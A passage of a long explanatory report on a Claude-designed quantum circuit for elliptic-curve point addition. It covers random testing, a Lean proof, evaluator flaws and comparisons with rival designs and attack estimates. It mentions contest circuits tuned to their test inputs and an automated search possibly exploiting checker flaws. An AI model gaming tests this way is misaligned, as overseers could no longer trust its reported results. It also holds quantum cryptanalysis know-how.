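Stray signs often come from a popular way of saving gates. A circuit can clear a temporary qubit by measuring it in a way that doesn't reveal its value. This takes no Toffoli gates, but half the time it flips the sign of every part of the superposition in which the qubit was 1. The circuit then has to flip those signs back. Gidney explained in an earlier blog post how a simulator can test this step. The simulator picks the measurement result at random, flips the sign when required, and checks at the end that the circuit has undone the flip. In Google's version, a circuit that omits the correction fails half of the tests in which the qubit was 1, so even a short series of tests exposes the mistake. Gidney also wanted testers to be able to choose the measurement results, to be sure of covering particular corner cases.

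For point addition, the public testing program draws 100,000 random inputs and accepts a circuit that fails on at most 20 of them, or 0.02 percent. The design uses this allowance by stopping early. According to 林, the circuit runs 533 rounds of divsteps, while the worst case needs 590. Inputs that need more than 533 are rare, and the circuit may get them wrong. Stopping at 533 saves the gates for 57 rounds and the space to store their branch history. The worst case of 590 is lower than the 724 given earlier, most likely because the circuit starts the counter at a different value, a known variation that shortens the worst case.

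A program can count the gates and qubits from the list of gates, without sampling, so the counts are as reliable as that program.

### What random tests can show

A circuit that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes one random test with probability 0.99, and 10,240 in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰²⁴⁰, which is less than 1 in 2¹²⁸. So when a circuit passes 10,240 tests without a failure, Khattar and colleagues conclude with overwhelming confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. With 102,400 passes and no failures, the bound drops to 0.1 percent at the same confidence.

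The test for the Claude circuit allows some failures, so the calculation is slightly different. The table gives a circuit's chance of passing at several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 100,000 tests | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 10 | 99.8 percent |
| 0.02 percent | 20 | 56 percent |
| 0.03 percent | 30 | 3.5 percent |
| 0.04 percent | 40 | 0.04 percent |

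A circuit that passes once therefore probably has a failure rate below about 0.03 percent. Its rate could still be slightly above the permitted 0.02 percent, and a search that submits many candidates will occasionally submit one that passes by chance. At the much higher confidence level that Khattar and colleagues use, a pass with 20 failures puts the rate below about 0.15 percent. Both limits rule out a design that fails on any sizable share of inputs, such as a recovery rule that works only for small numbers.

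A flawed circuit is more likely to pass a test when its designers know which inputs the test will use. Crichigno and Flammia report that some approximate circuits in the ecdsa.fail contest were tuned to their test inputs. Such a circuit might stop after too few rounds and still work on every test input. Google's verifier prevents this by deriving the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit file, so changing even one gate changes the inputs. A secret number mixed into the fingerprint keeps competitors from adding pointless gates until they get an easy set of inputs. For the Claude circuit, the simplest safeguard is to run the finished design on new inputs, which anyone with the public code can do.

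### Why rare failures are acceptable

Shor's algorithm can use an addition routine that gives a wrong answer once in 5,000 times, because the algorithm's final result is easy to check. When a run yields a candidate for the secret number k, an ordinary computer multiplies the base point by the candidate and compares the result with the public key. If they differ, the attacker runs the algorithm again. A small error rate therefore makes a run somewhat more likely to fail, but it cannot cause anyone to accept a wrong key.

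The effect of these failures on a run depends on the superposition. A circuit with a failure rate of 0.02 percent is wrong on 0.02 percent of the superposition's parts in a single run. Khattar and colleagues show that a failure rate of ε changes the chance of any later measurement result by at most 2√ε, which is 2.8 percentage points for a rate of 0.02 percent and 20 points for 1 percent. The real effect may be much smaller. But because of the square root, the failure rate must be very low to guarantee a negligible effect, and the errors add up because a full run repeats the addition many times.

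The bound also requires the tester to draw each input with the same probability that it has in the superposition. Random points on the curve are a reasonable stand-in, because the pairs (u, v) in Shor's algorithm lead to points scattered over the whole curve. They match less closely early in a run, when only a few digits of u have been used and the circuit operates on a limited set of points. There is no obvious reason why divsteps would fail more often on those points than on others, but the tests do not rule it out.

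Random tests also don't establish that the circuit handles any particular input correctly. The usual slope formula divides by zero when the two points have the same x-coordinate. Two random points on a 256-bit curve almost never do, so a circuit that mishandled this case would almost certainly pass any feasible number of random tests. This would be a serious flaw in a cryptographic library, where an attacker could supply such points, but it hardly affects the result of Shor's algorithm, because nobody picks the points individually and the case is so rare.

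### What the Lean proof covers

Unlike the random tests, a Lean proof holds for every input its theorem describes. This project's proof covers the limit of 590 rounds and the mathematics of recovering earlier branches from current values, but not the complete circuit or the resource counts.

Even if the recovery formula is correct, the code that builds the circuit could apply it to the wrong register or leave out a sign correction. Random tests are good at finding such mistakes, which usually make a large share of the outputs wrong. The proof of the formula is better at distinguishing a formula that always holds from one that fails for one input in a billion, so the proof and the tests together make a stronger case than either would alone.

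A theorem about the whole circuit would be harder to state, because the circuit is designed to give wrong results for some inputs. The theorem would have to give the share of inputs that need more than 533 rounds, which is much easier to measure than to prove. Even with fully proved programs, like those Kohli reported from Google DeepMind, someone has to check that the formal specification describes the intended task, because Lean checks only the statement it is given.

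### Repeating the results

Because the code is public, other researchers can rerun the evaluator on new inputs, recount the gates and qubits, and recheck the proof in Lean. They can also read the rules and judge whether the test is strict enough. The published results file marks each successful circuit "OK", but 林 points out that this result comes from the team's own tool. A second simulator written by different programmers would provide a more independent check, since the two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

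No independent replication of the elliptic-curve point-addition circuit appears to have been published by early December 2026. But other researchers have reused the method. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) follows the workflow of Gu and colleagues to design circuits that price financial contracts. The researchers fixed the task, the required accuracy, the rules for counting resources and the search budget. In the later runs, Claude proposed up to four different architectures in a separate session before it wrote any circuit. This is some evidence that the approach works on other problems, but it doesn't test the point-addition circuit.

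Replication would be useful because published circuits of this kind have contained mistakes before, without any AI involved. *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits* (2025) used classical simulation and unit tests, which check one component at a time, to find four inconsistencies in the leading work on point addition.

### When the checker is wrong

All these tests depend on the evaluator, which can also have bugs. Crichigno and Flammia found a loophole in theirs by running it on broken circuits. Testers of the Claude circuit could likewise remove a sign correction or an uncomputation step and check that the evaluator rejects the result.

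A more public case, also involving point addition, came in April 2026. The Google-led group had kept its circuits private for security reasons and released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, in this case the circuit. The proof certified that a checking program had run the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, found the right answers and counted the gates and qubits. About two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits announced, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, that the checking program had flaws. The company had produced a proof, accepted by Google's verification software, for a point addition with no Toffoli gates, which no genuine quantum circuit could achieve.

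The proof's cryptography correctly showed that the checking program had run and accepted its input, but the program could accept inputs that it should have rejected. According to Trail of Bits, Google's researchers responded quickly and patched the proof, and the flaws do not affect their scientific claims. This assessment of the claims seems reasonable, because showing that a false proof was possible does not show that Google's own figures were false. Trail of Bits also credits Google with publishing the simulator and thorough instructions, without which it could not have found the problems.

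The episode is relevant to the Claude circuit because an automated search can accidentally find the kind of flaws that Trail of Bits looked for deliberately. However, Google kept its circuits secret, so outsiders could rely only on the checking program. The Claude circuit is public, so anyone who doubts the evaluator can examine the circuit with another tool.

### Noise and running time

The evaluator does not account for the errors that real gates make. At one error per thousand operations, the rate that the Google-led group assumed for its hardware, a single run of the 4-million-gate version would produce about 4,000 errors in its Toffoli gates alone. The design therefore needs error correction, which nobody tested as part of this work. Antipov lists fast decoders (programs that use error checks to work out which faults have occurred) and complex control electronics among the things a practical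 machine would still need.

Checking for faults requires a different kind of test. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Aritra Lahiri and Florian Marquardt use a program that inserts an error after each gate, follows its effects to the end of the circuit, and checks whether the error-correcting code could still correct them. For stronger codes, the program also tests combinations of errors. Testing combinations is practical for the small circuits that prepare or manipulate a few encoded qubits, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the circuit.

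The evaluator doesn't measure running time either. That time depends on the factors a Toffoli count leaves out and also on how long the machine waits for its decoder, so two machines could run the same circuit correctly but take very different times to finish.

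## Where does the factor of 17 come from, and how do rival designs compare?

The factor of 17 compares the Toffoli counts of two circuits that each perform one point addition. According to the reported figures, the low-qubit baseline uses about 70 million Toffoli gates and 838 qubits, while Claude's circuit uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits. The baseline therefore uses about 17.5 times as many Toffoli gates, and Claude's circuit uses 11.6 percent more qubits, so both headline ratios are correct.

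The factor of 17 is large partly because the baseline uses more gates to save qubits. Several other published designs use fewer Toffoli gates than Claude's circuit, though most need more qubits. One contest entry, reported the day before the Claude preprint appeared, seems to need fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than Claude's circuit.

### The low-qubit baseline

Luo and colleagues published a circuit with 1,333 qubits in April 2026. Their July version, the baseline, has 835. Its abstract gives 1,098 and 1,175 as the previous best figures. According to PostQuantum's *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026), the 1,098 figure is wrong because of a typo in the earlier paper by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, whose corrected figure for a 256-bit curve is 1,193. That makes the Google-led group's 1,175 the previous best, and 835 is 29 percent below it.

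The 835 qubits consist of three registers of 256 qubits, one control qubit and 66 helper qubits. This breakdown does not explain why the comparison with Claude's circuit uses 838. PostQuantum says it is unclear whether the total includes the 16 qubits that select a point from a lookup table, but adding those would give 851. The gap of three could arise because the two teams count helper qubits slightly differently. It hardly affects the comparison, since Claude's circuit has about 12 percent more qubits by either count.

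The figure of 70 million Toffoli gates is harder to confirm from the published total. PostQuantum gives 2³⁰·⁶³, or about 1.66 billion, Toffoli gates for a complete run of Shor's algorithm with the July design. Dividing that by the 28 additions in Schrottenloher's count gives about 59 million per addition, which would reduce the factor of 17 to about 15. However, Luo and colleagues use a different kind of lookup table with signed entries, and may need fewer than 28 additions.

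The baseline circuit uses many gates partly because it is exact, meaning that its design allows no failures. Claude's circuit saves gates and memory by tolerating rare failures. PostQuantum reports that Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google-led white paper, had expected an exact circuit as small as the baseline to need 100 times as many Toffoli gates as it does. PostQuantum infers that an approximate version would probably use fewer gates. Part of the factor of 17 may therefore come from tolerating failures, so not all of it should be credited to Claude's method of inversion.

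Another reason is that the last few qubits are the hardest to remove. Storing the two coordinates of a point in the ordinary way takes 512 qubits, which leaves about 325 for everything else in the baseline and 423 in Claude's circuit. Claude's circuit therefore has 12 percent more qubits in total but about 30 percent more working space. To work in so little space, Luo and colleagues not only share registers as described earlier but also free a whole 256-qubit register partway through each division by measuring it, and later correct the signs that the measurement flipped.

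### Google's circuits and Schrottenloher's

In March 2026 the Google-led group gave upper bounds for its two unpublished point-addition circuits. One uses at most 1,175 qubits and about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and about 2.1 million. Gidney had found a much better method for point addition a year before he wrote the blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (1 June 2026), but he had not yet published the method. Any ranking of public designs therefore leaves out specialists' unpublished work.

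Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, then published an open design with similar performance, also in two versions. The qubit-saving version uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.39 million (2²¹·¹⁹) Toffoli gates per addition. The gate-saving version uses 1,446 qubits and about 1.86 million (2²⁰·⁸³) Toffoli gates. Compared with Google's bounds, each version uses about 1.5 percent more qubits and 11 percent fewer Toffoli gates.

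The second part of the circuit replays the recorded choices of Euclid's algorithm. This directly performs the division or multiplication that point addition needs, avoiding several separate multiplications. The number of qubits also peaks in this part, because the circuit has to hold the record and two full-length numbers. Schrottenloher notes that a more compact record would save roughly 60 qubits on a 256-bit curve but would probably require more gates.

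Claude's circuit uses 22 percent fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's qubit-saving version but 67 percent more Toffoli gates. Compared with the gate-saving version, it uses 35 percent fewer qubits but a little more than twice as many Toffoli gates. These differences are all much smaller than a factor of 17.

The three designs also differ in how thoroughly they were tested. For speed, Schrottenloher's simulation replaces exact components, such as adders, with ordinary arithmetic instead of running every gate. According to PostQuantum, the tests of the Luo circuit check its construction, layout and resource counts but do not prove that the full 256-bit circuit is correct. The random tests of Claude's circuit tracked every gate, so its figures are somewhat more trustworthy, although mistakes in the other two designs would have to be very large to change the comparison.

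### The ecdsa.fail competition

The closest competitor to Claude's search was the open contest ecdsa.fail. Its organizers built it around the simulator that the Google-led group released in March. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the results up to 26 July and a few later ones. More than 100 people took part, most of them with AI agents, and the leaderboard accepted over 400 improvements. Participants could build on each other's circuits. A circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates it executes. Apart from the averaging, the same product guided Claude's search.

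The contest started from a circuit with 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, for a score of 10.75 billion. That circuit has about the same number of Toffoli gates as Claude's but nearly three times as many qubits. By 26 July the best entry had 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates, cutting the score by 86 percent to 1.50 billion. Like Schrottenloher's design, this entry records the choices made in Euclid's algorithm and replays them. A September paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), uses the same approach.

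A later entry was the first with fewer than a million Toffoli gates. It has 952,707 of them and 1,321 qubits, for a score of 1.26 billion. Its designers found a form of Euclid's algorithm that does not need to compare long numbers. Claude's circuit uses a different method, divsteps, and avoiding those comparisons is one of the main advantages of that method too.

Some participants tried to minimize qubits instead. By 26 July their best entry had 825 qubits, and a later one had 813, which is 22 fewer than the Luo design, the low-qubit baseline. Both entries appeared before the Claude preprint, so in October the Luo design no longer had the fewest qubits of any public circuit. It still had the fewest among designs that research teams had published outside the contest.

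The entry that matters most for Claude's circuit was reported on 14 October. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, describes a point addition that uses 893 qubits and stays within Google's published Toffoli-gate bound. The article also examines a claim that the circuit reduces the number of physical qubits by 25 percent. The comparison is evidently with Google's qubit-saving circuit, which has 1,175 qubits and a bound of about 2.7 million Toffoli gates, since 893 is 24 percent below 1,175.

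That bound is enough to compare the reported figures without an exact gate count. The entry uses 42 fewer qubits than Claude's circuit and at least 1.3 million fewer Toffoli gates. It would still use fewer gates if the bound meant Google's limit of 90 million Toffoli gates for a whole attack, because 90 million divided by 28 additions is about 3.2 million, compared with Claude's 4 million. On the published numbers, an entry in the contest had beaten this Claude circuit on both measures a day before the preprint appeared.

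The table lists the designs by date. All figures are for one point addition. The cost products use unrounded figures where available.

| Date in 2026 | Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Cost product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Google-led group, qubit-saving | 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| March | Google-led group, gate-saving | 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| June | Schrottenloher, qubit-saving | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
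| June | Schrottenloher, gate-saving | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| July | Luo and colleagues | 838 (835 in their own count) | About 70 million | 59 billion |
| By 26 July | ecdsa.fail, best score at that date | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.5 billion |
| After 26 July | ecdsa.fail, under a million gates | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.3 billion |
| 14 October | ecdsa.fail, 893-qubit entry | 893 | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.4 billion |
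| 15 October | Claude Mythos 5 | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |

### Differences in the rules

The table doesn't show that the contest entries have an easier task. A contest circuit adds a fixed point, known in advance, to a point held in qubits. In the version of Shor's algorithm with 28 additions, the circuit must instead select the point to add from a lookup table of 65,536 points. The index is in superposition, so the selected point is too.

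Long and colleagues adapted their best July circuit to this requirement, and it grew from 1,151 to 1,162 qubits and from about 1.30 to 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Even with 30 percent more gates, the product of its qubit and Toffoli counts is about 1.96 billion, roughly half that of Claude's circuit. If the 893-qubit entry started from Google's 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a 30 percent increase would also leave it below Claude's 4 million, although the low-qubit circuit might be harder to adapt.

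Schrottenloher's figures also leave out part of the lookup. Selecting the points takes 16 more qubits and three table lookups, which together use 196,608 Toffoli gates. With these included, the product of qubits and Toffoli gates is about 3.0 billion for the gate-saving version and 3.1 billion for the qubit-saving version. Both are still below Claude's 3.7 billion, whether or not Claude's figure includes a lookup.

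The permitted failure rate also differs. The adapted contest circuit failed on about 190 of 100,000 random inputs (99.809 percent were correct), too many to pass the Claude project's test, which allows 20. Meeting the stricter limit would take more gates or qubits, but the increase would probably be small compared with the 2.3 million Toffoli gates that separate the two circuits, because designers can usually make rare failures much rarer by adding a few more rounds.

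The contest also counts the average number of Toffoli gates a circuit executes, which is lower than the number it contains because some gates run only if an earlier measurement gives a particular result. Long and colleagues decline to say that their circuits formally beat Google's or Schrottenloher's, because the tasks and counting rules are not identical. The same caution applies to Claude's circuit. The most reliable way to compare it with the 893-qubit entry would be to run both through one evaluator with the same interface and failure limit.

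The prime for secp256k1 lies just below 2²⁵⁶, which makes it easier to bring a large result back into range after a multiplication or doubling. Schrottenloher's best figures rely on this. The version that works for any prime uses the same numbers of qubits but about 50 percent more Toffoli gates, so its products of qubits and Toffoli gates, 4.1 and 4.3 billion, are higher than Claude's. If Claude's circuit makes little use of the prime's special form, its inversion method is more competitive than it appears in the table, and could even beat Schrottenloher's on curves whose primes lack that form.

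### How the ranking depends on the measure

Both of Schrottenloher's versions and both of Google's bounds beat Claude's circuit on the cost product, the score that guided Claude's search. The best contest entries beat it by a factor of 2.5 to 3. By this score alone, Claude improved greatly on the Luo design but did not catch up with the state of the art as of June.

Other measures favor designs with fewer qubits. Khattar and colleagues give qubits extra weight when they score their decoder, and a simple way to do something similar here is to multiply the Toffoli count by the square of the qubit count. Claude's circuit then scores about 3.50 trillion. Schrottenloher's gate-saving version falls behind it at 3.90 trillion, but the qubit-saving version stays slightly ahead at 3.40 trillion.

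The order therefore reverses for only one of Schrottenloher's two versions. The remaining 3 percent gap is small enough to depend on what each count includes. Adding the table lookup to the qubit-saving version raises its score to 3.78 trillion, which would put it behind Claude's circuit if Claude's figures already include the lookup. Both of Google's circuits fall behind Claude's, at about 3.7 and 4.3 trillion. The contest's best entries stay well ahead, at about 1.7 trillion each, and the 893-qubit entry scores at most 2.2 trillion.

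The weight on qubits can also vary continuously if the score is the Toffoli count multiplied by the qubit count raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary product of the two counts, and a power of 2 counts qubits twice. Claude's circuit overtakes Schrottenloher's gate-saving version at a power of about 1.8 and the qubit-saving version at about 2.1. The Luo design, which is the chosen baseline, would overtake Claude's only at a power of about 26, and no sensible measure would weight qubits that heavily. This is the best argument for Claude's circuit over the baseline. Using 17 times as many gates to save about 100 qubits makes sense only if the machine has no room for those qubits.

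A strict limit on qubits could make that happen. For example, the Luo design fits on a machine with 900 logical qubits and Claude's circuit does not, not counting qubits needed by the rest of the algorithm. Both fit on a machine with 1,000, where Claude's is far better. Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits need a larger machine. Leaving out the contest, Claude's circuit is the best choice for machines with between 935 and 1,174 logical qubits. Above that range, the best choice depends on whether the spare qubits would be more useful for something else, such as running more operations at once.

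The contest's 893-qubit entry would fit on any machine that can hold Claude's published 935-qubit circuit, and would execute fewer Toffoli gates. If it keeps that advantage under the same rules, Claude's published circuit is not the best one available for any machine size. Some of the other circuits from Claude's search might compare better.

### A better tradeoff

Gu and colleagues claim less for the elliptic-curve task than for the other seven, where both counts fell and a single factor can summarize each improvement. In their abstract, they give no factor for this task and claim only a substantially better tradeoff between Toffoli gates and qubits for modular inversion.

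This wording suits the evidence because no earlier circuit was best in both qubits and gates. Claude's circuit reduces the Toffoli gate count by a factor of 17 compared with the Luo design. It uses 1.7 times as many gates as Schrottenloher's qubit-saving version, but fewer qubits. Either number alone would be misleading, and a graph of qubits against Toffoli gates shows the contribution more clearly. Before October, the research teams' designs left a wide gap between 835 and 1,175 qubits. Claude's circuit falls in that gap, and its gate count is much closer to that of the 1,175-qubit design. It uses 12 percent more qubits than the Luo design and 94 percent fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher's qubit-saving version uses another 27 percent more qubits than Claude's circuit and only 40 percent fewer gates.

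The tradeoff claim also concerns modular inversion, while the table compares complete point additions. A better inversion method does not guarantee the best complete circuit, since the multiplications and register handling around it also use gates and qubits. The contest's participants spent months improving these other parts as well, whereas Claude's 53-hour search may have left more room for routine improvements. This possibility is a reason to take the architecture seriously even though the circuit does not lead the table, but only further work could confirm it.

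Gu and colleagues do not mention the contest in their abstract, although its best public score had been less than half of Claude's since July. Readers who see only the factor of 17 could easily assume that it measures improvement over the best circuit of any kind. A comparison that also included Schrottenloher's design and the contest entries, with a note on the different rules, would give them a more accurate picture.

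Anthropic's post makes a broader claim than the paper. Its summary introduces eight tasks and says, without noting any exceptions, that Claude found designs that improve on the best published circuits. Readers have taken this to mean all eight, but the paper reports lower counts on both measures for seven. The two statements are compatible if a better tradeoff counts as an improvement. For the elliptic-curve task, though, "the best published circuits" has to mean the best at a similar number of qubits, and even then the 893-qubit entry makes the claim doubtful.

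## What does the circuit change in estimates of the threat to elliptic-curve cryptography?

The Claude circuit has not lowered any published estimate of what it would take to break a 256-bit curve. Gu and colleagues report the resources needed for point addition, and their abstract gives no figure for a whole attack. 林 likewise describes the results as the logical resources needed for particular tasks. As of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have used the circuit to estimate the resources for a whole attack, and the published estimates with the fewest gates use other point-addition circuits. The circuit does show that a machine with fewer than 1,000 logical qubits would not need the very high gate count of the Luo design, but the 893-qubit entry in the ecdsa.fail contest had already shown this.

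### From one addition to a whole attack

To estimate the gates needed for a whole attack, designers multiply the count for one point addition by the number of additions, then add the gates used to look up precomputed points. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, work through this calculation for a design by Häner and colleagues at the quantum-computing company IonQ. In that design, the numbers u and v have 466 binary digits between them. The first lookup handles 18 digits by loading a point directly into the empty register. The other 448 are handled in groups of 16, which requires 28 additions. Each addition takes about 1.2 million Toffoli gates, plus nearly 200,000 for three table lookups. The total is 39.3 million Toffoli gates, and the 28 additions account for 99.3 percent of them.

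Häner and colleagues estimate that a run yields the key 86 percent of the time, so at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.7 percent of the time. They can prove a success rate of only 55 percent, and at that rate an attacker would need six attempts rather than three to be 99 percent sure of getting the key.

An estimate for the whole attack also has to allow for occasional wrong additions, even early in a run, when the points are less random than those in the tests. Häner and colleagues add a fresh random point to every table, so that each addition works on a random pair of points and the tests apply to the whole run. The same method would probably work with Claude's circuit, because the method changes the tables but not the addition.

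The table gives the main published estimates. The Google-led group's figures are the limits it announced in March 2026. The news article *new quantum computing advances heighten threat to elliptic curve cryptosystems* (2026) reported them at the time.

| Whole attack | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-led group, qubit-saving | Under 1,200 | Under 90 million | Circuit unpublished |
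| Google-led group, gate-saving | Under 1,450 | Under 70 million | Circuit unpublished |
| Schrottenloher, qubit-saving | 1,192 | 72 million | Circuit public |
| Schrottenloher, gate-saving | 1,446 | 58 million | Circuit public |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39 million | About three runs |
| Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 12 million | 102 runs |
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 1.7 billion | Exact arithmetic |
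| Chevignard and colleagues | 1,193 | 270 to 550 billion | About 22 runs |

The range in the last row is wide because two secondary accounts disagree. PostQuantum gives about 2³⁸ gates per run, and Guang and colleagues give about 2³⁹. PostQuantum also lists Google's two totals as 81 and 64 million, a little below the announced limits. Those totals match 28 additions at Google's limits for a single addition, plus the lookups, so the published figures are consistent.

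Two figures of 70 million are easy to confuse. Google's 70 million Toffoli gates are for a whole attack, while the figure reported for the Luo design is for one point addition. Dividing Google's figure by the 4 million gates of Claude's circuit gives about 17, the same as the headline ratio, but this compares a whole attack with a single addition. Google's circuits need fewer gates per addition than Claude's does.

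A full attack using the Luo design takes about 20 times as many Toffoli gates as one using Google's qubit-saving version. PostQuantum advises security teams that using fewer qubits does not reduce the total resources an attack needs, since a smaller machine may need as many or more if it has to run 20 times as many of the most demanding operations.

### Why the savings shrink on real hardware

Google's estimate of fewer than half a million physical qubits for 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits works out to at most 350 to 420 physical qubits per logical qubit. But not all of the physical qubits store data. Some prepare magic states, special states that the machine uses up when it performs Toffoli gates, and others carry information between logical qubits. A circuit with fewer logical qubits doesn't necessarily need fewer physical qubits for these tasks.

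The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on how reliable the logical qubit has to be. Guang and colleagues multiply a run's qubits by its Toffoli gates and call the product the run's volume. Claude's search used the same product to score circuits. Any logical qubit can fail at any step, so the error rate per qubit and gate has to stay well below one divided by the volume. The volume is 57 billion for the IonQ design and about 1.4 trillion for the Luo design, so the Luo design's logical qubits have to be about 24 times as reliable, and each will need somewhat more hardware.

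The extra hardware is modest, because error correction improves quickly with size. The surface code stores each logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. At the error rate Google assumed, widening the patch by two qubits makes logical errors about ten times rarer, by a common rule of thumb. In the simplest layout, widening a patch from 23 to 25 qubits raises its total from about 1,060 physical qubits to about 1,250, including those that perform the checks. Google's design packs logical qubits more tightly, judging by its average, but the same reasoning applies.

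A lower gate count mainly reduces running time. A circuit with a tenth of the gates finishes in a tenth of the time if the gates run one after another. It can also tolerate an error rate ten times as high, so it can use a smaller error-correction patch, which saves about 15 percent of the physical qubits. A machine running a circuit with 17 times fewer Toffoli gates would therefore finish much sooner but need only somewhat fewer physical qubits.

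Saving logical qubits reduces the machine's size more directly, though still not in proportion. In October, Ivezic tested the claim that the contest's 893-qubit entry needs 25 percent fewer physical qubits. The claim effectively applies the 24 percent saving in logical qubits to physical qubits. This would be right if every physical qubit stored data and every patch stayed the same size. If a quarter of the machine prepared magic states and that part didn't shrink, the saving would be 18 percent. The 25 percent figure could be right for a particular machine, but confirming it would require a detailed layout of that machine.

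Other error-correcting codes change the conversion from logical to physical qubits far more than any of these circuits do. Estimates by the company Oratomic rely on quantum low-density parity-check codes, which use interactions between distant physical qubits. According to Hengyun Zhou, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted in Physics World, such codes typically encode one logical qubit for every ten physical ones, and rates now reach one in two. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a code from Caltech and Oratomic that encodes 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, or five data qubits per logical qubit. This count excludes the qubits that perform the checks. In simulations, the code failed twice in 15 billion operations. That may not be reliable enough yet, since the IonQ design needs an error rate well below one in 57 billion, although the two figures may not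 be directly comparable.

About 100 logical qubits separate Claude's circuit from the Luo design. At Google's average of roughly 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, the difference is about 40,000 physical qubits, which is a strong reason to use fewer logical qubits. At ten physical qubits per logical qubit, it is 1,000, and a designer would gladly use the extra 100 logical qubits to avoid most of the gates. The value of Claude's tradeoff therefore depends on the choice of error-correcting code, which is not part of the circuit.

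The hardware makes a similar difference. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 physical qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two main kinds of hardware error, so they need less error correction. The estimate is less than a twentieth of the half a million physical qubits in Google's attack on a 256-bit curve, even though recent circuits for 2,048-bit RSA need around a billion Toffoli gates, more than ten times as many as Google's attack. For elliptic curves, the same paper describes an older inversion method, Kaliski's algorithm, and identifies inversion as the most resource-intensive part of a point addition. Better inversion circuits could therefore help on this hardware too.

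### Fast and slow machines

Google said its improved attack could recover the key behind a Bitcoin address in under ten minutes. Running the attack's 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates one after another in that time would mean completing one every 7 to 9 microseconds. An estimate on paper can't guarantee that speed, because the machine must also decode its error checks fast enough to keep up.

That figure is for superconducting hardware. The main alternative for attacks of this kind is neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and can move around. Superconducting circuits operate much faster but are fixed in place, while physicists can arrange thousands of atoms as they like (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Movable atoms suit error-correcting codes that need long-distance connections, so a neutral-atom machine could use fewer physical qubits but take longer.

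A circuit with fewer gates saves more time on a slower machine, which may have to maintain its logical qubits for days. A machine that completes a Toffoli gate every 10 microseconds spends 10 seconds on a million of them, while one that takes a millisecond per gate spends almost 17 minutes.

On a fast machine, saving minutes can still matter for attacks on Bitcoin. Many addresses hide the public key until the owner spends from them. The key then appears in the pending transaction, which the network takes about ten minutes on average to confirm. An attacker who recovers the private key within that time can try to redirect the money. A slow machine could not recover the key in time, but it could attack the many addresses whose public keys have been visible for years, where an extra day makes little difference.

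Qubits are usually the scarcer resource on superconducting hardware, since each logical qubit needs hundreds of fixed physical ones. Claude's circuit uses fewer logical qubits and more gates than the circuits of Google and Schrottenloher, so its advantage over them would be greatest on a fast machine with few qubits. It uses more logical qubits and fewer gates than the Luo design, so its advantage over that design would be greatest on a slow machine. PostQuantum points out that Luo and colleagues have not analyzed how many of their gates could run at the same time, so nobody knows how long their attack would take on either kind of machine.

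An attacker could also divide the work into shorter runs. The main design of Guang and colleagues uses 102 runs, each with a volume 3.87 times smaller than one run of the IonQ design. Each run yields part of the key, and an ordinary computer combines the results. The total volume is almost nine times that of three IonQ runs, so the attacker does more work overall, but the limit on errors is looser. The number of runs is fixed beforehand, so several machines could share them.

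Splitting can shrink the runs only so much, because a run that handles too few digits reveals almost nothing about the key. Guang and colleagues prove that, within their budget, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 if the attacker fixes the runs in advance. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient additions and smaller tables. Improvements to point addition, including any that follow from Claude's method, would add to the gain from splitting.

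### How far current machines have to go

In July 2026 PostQuantum put the public record at about 96 verified logical qubits, set by QuEra in January. The Luo design needs almost nine times as many, Claude's point addition almost ten times, and Google's qubit-saving attack about twelve times. The gap is wider in physical qubits. Google's figure of half a million is on the order of a hundred times the number in the largest existing machines, which Anthropic puts in the thousands.

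Counting qubits makes the remaining work look easier than it is. The 96 logical qubits in QuEra's record have error rates too high for a calculation of many millions of Toffoli gates, and nobody has shown that such a machine can decode its error checks and supply magic states throughout a long run. PostQuantum assesses machines on nine capabilities, and the number of logical qubits is only one of them. A circuit with fewer gates relaxes some of these requirements, since the machine has to stay free of errors for less time, but it doesn't supply any of the missing capabilities.

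The lowest published qubit count for an attack on a 256-bit curve fell from 2,330 in 2017 to 2,124 in 2020, and is now 835. Khattar and colleagues say that participants in the ecdsa.fail contest roughly halved the Toffoli counts within months of Google's March estimate. Anyone judging how close an attack is should therefore expect these requirements to keep falling, although PostQuantum thinks most of the remaining uncertainty lies in hardware and error correction.

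### How commentators read the result

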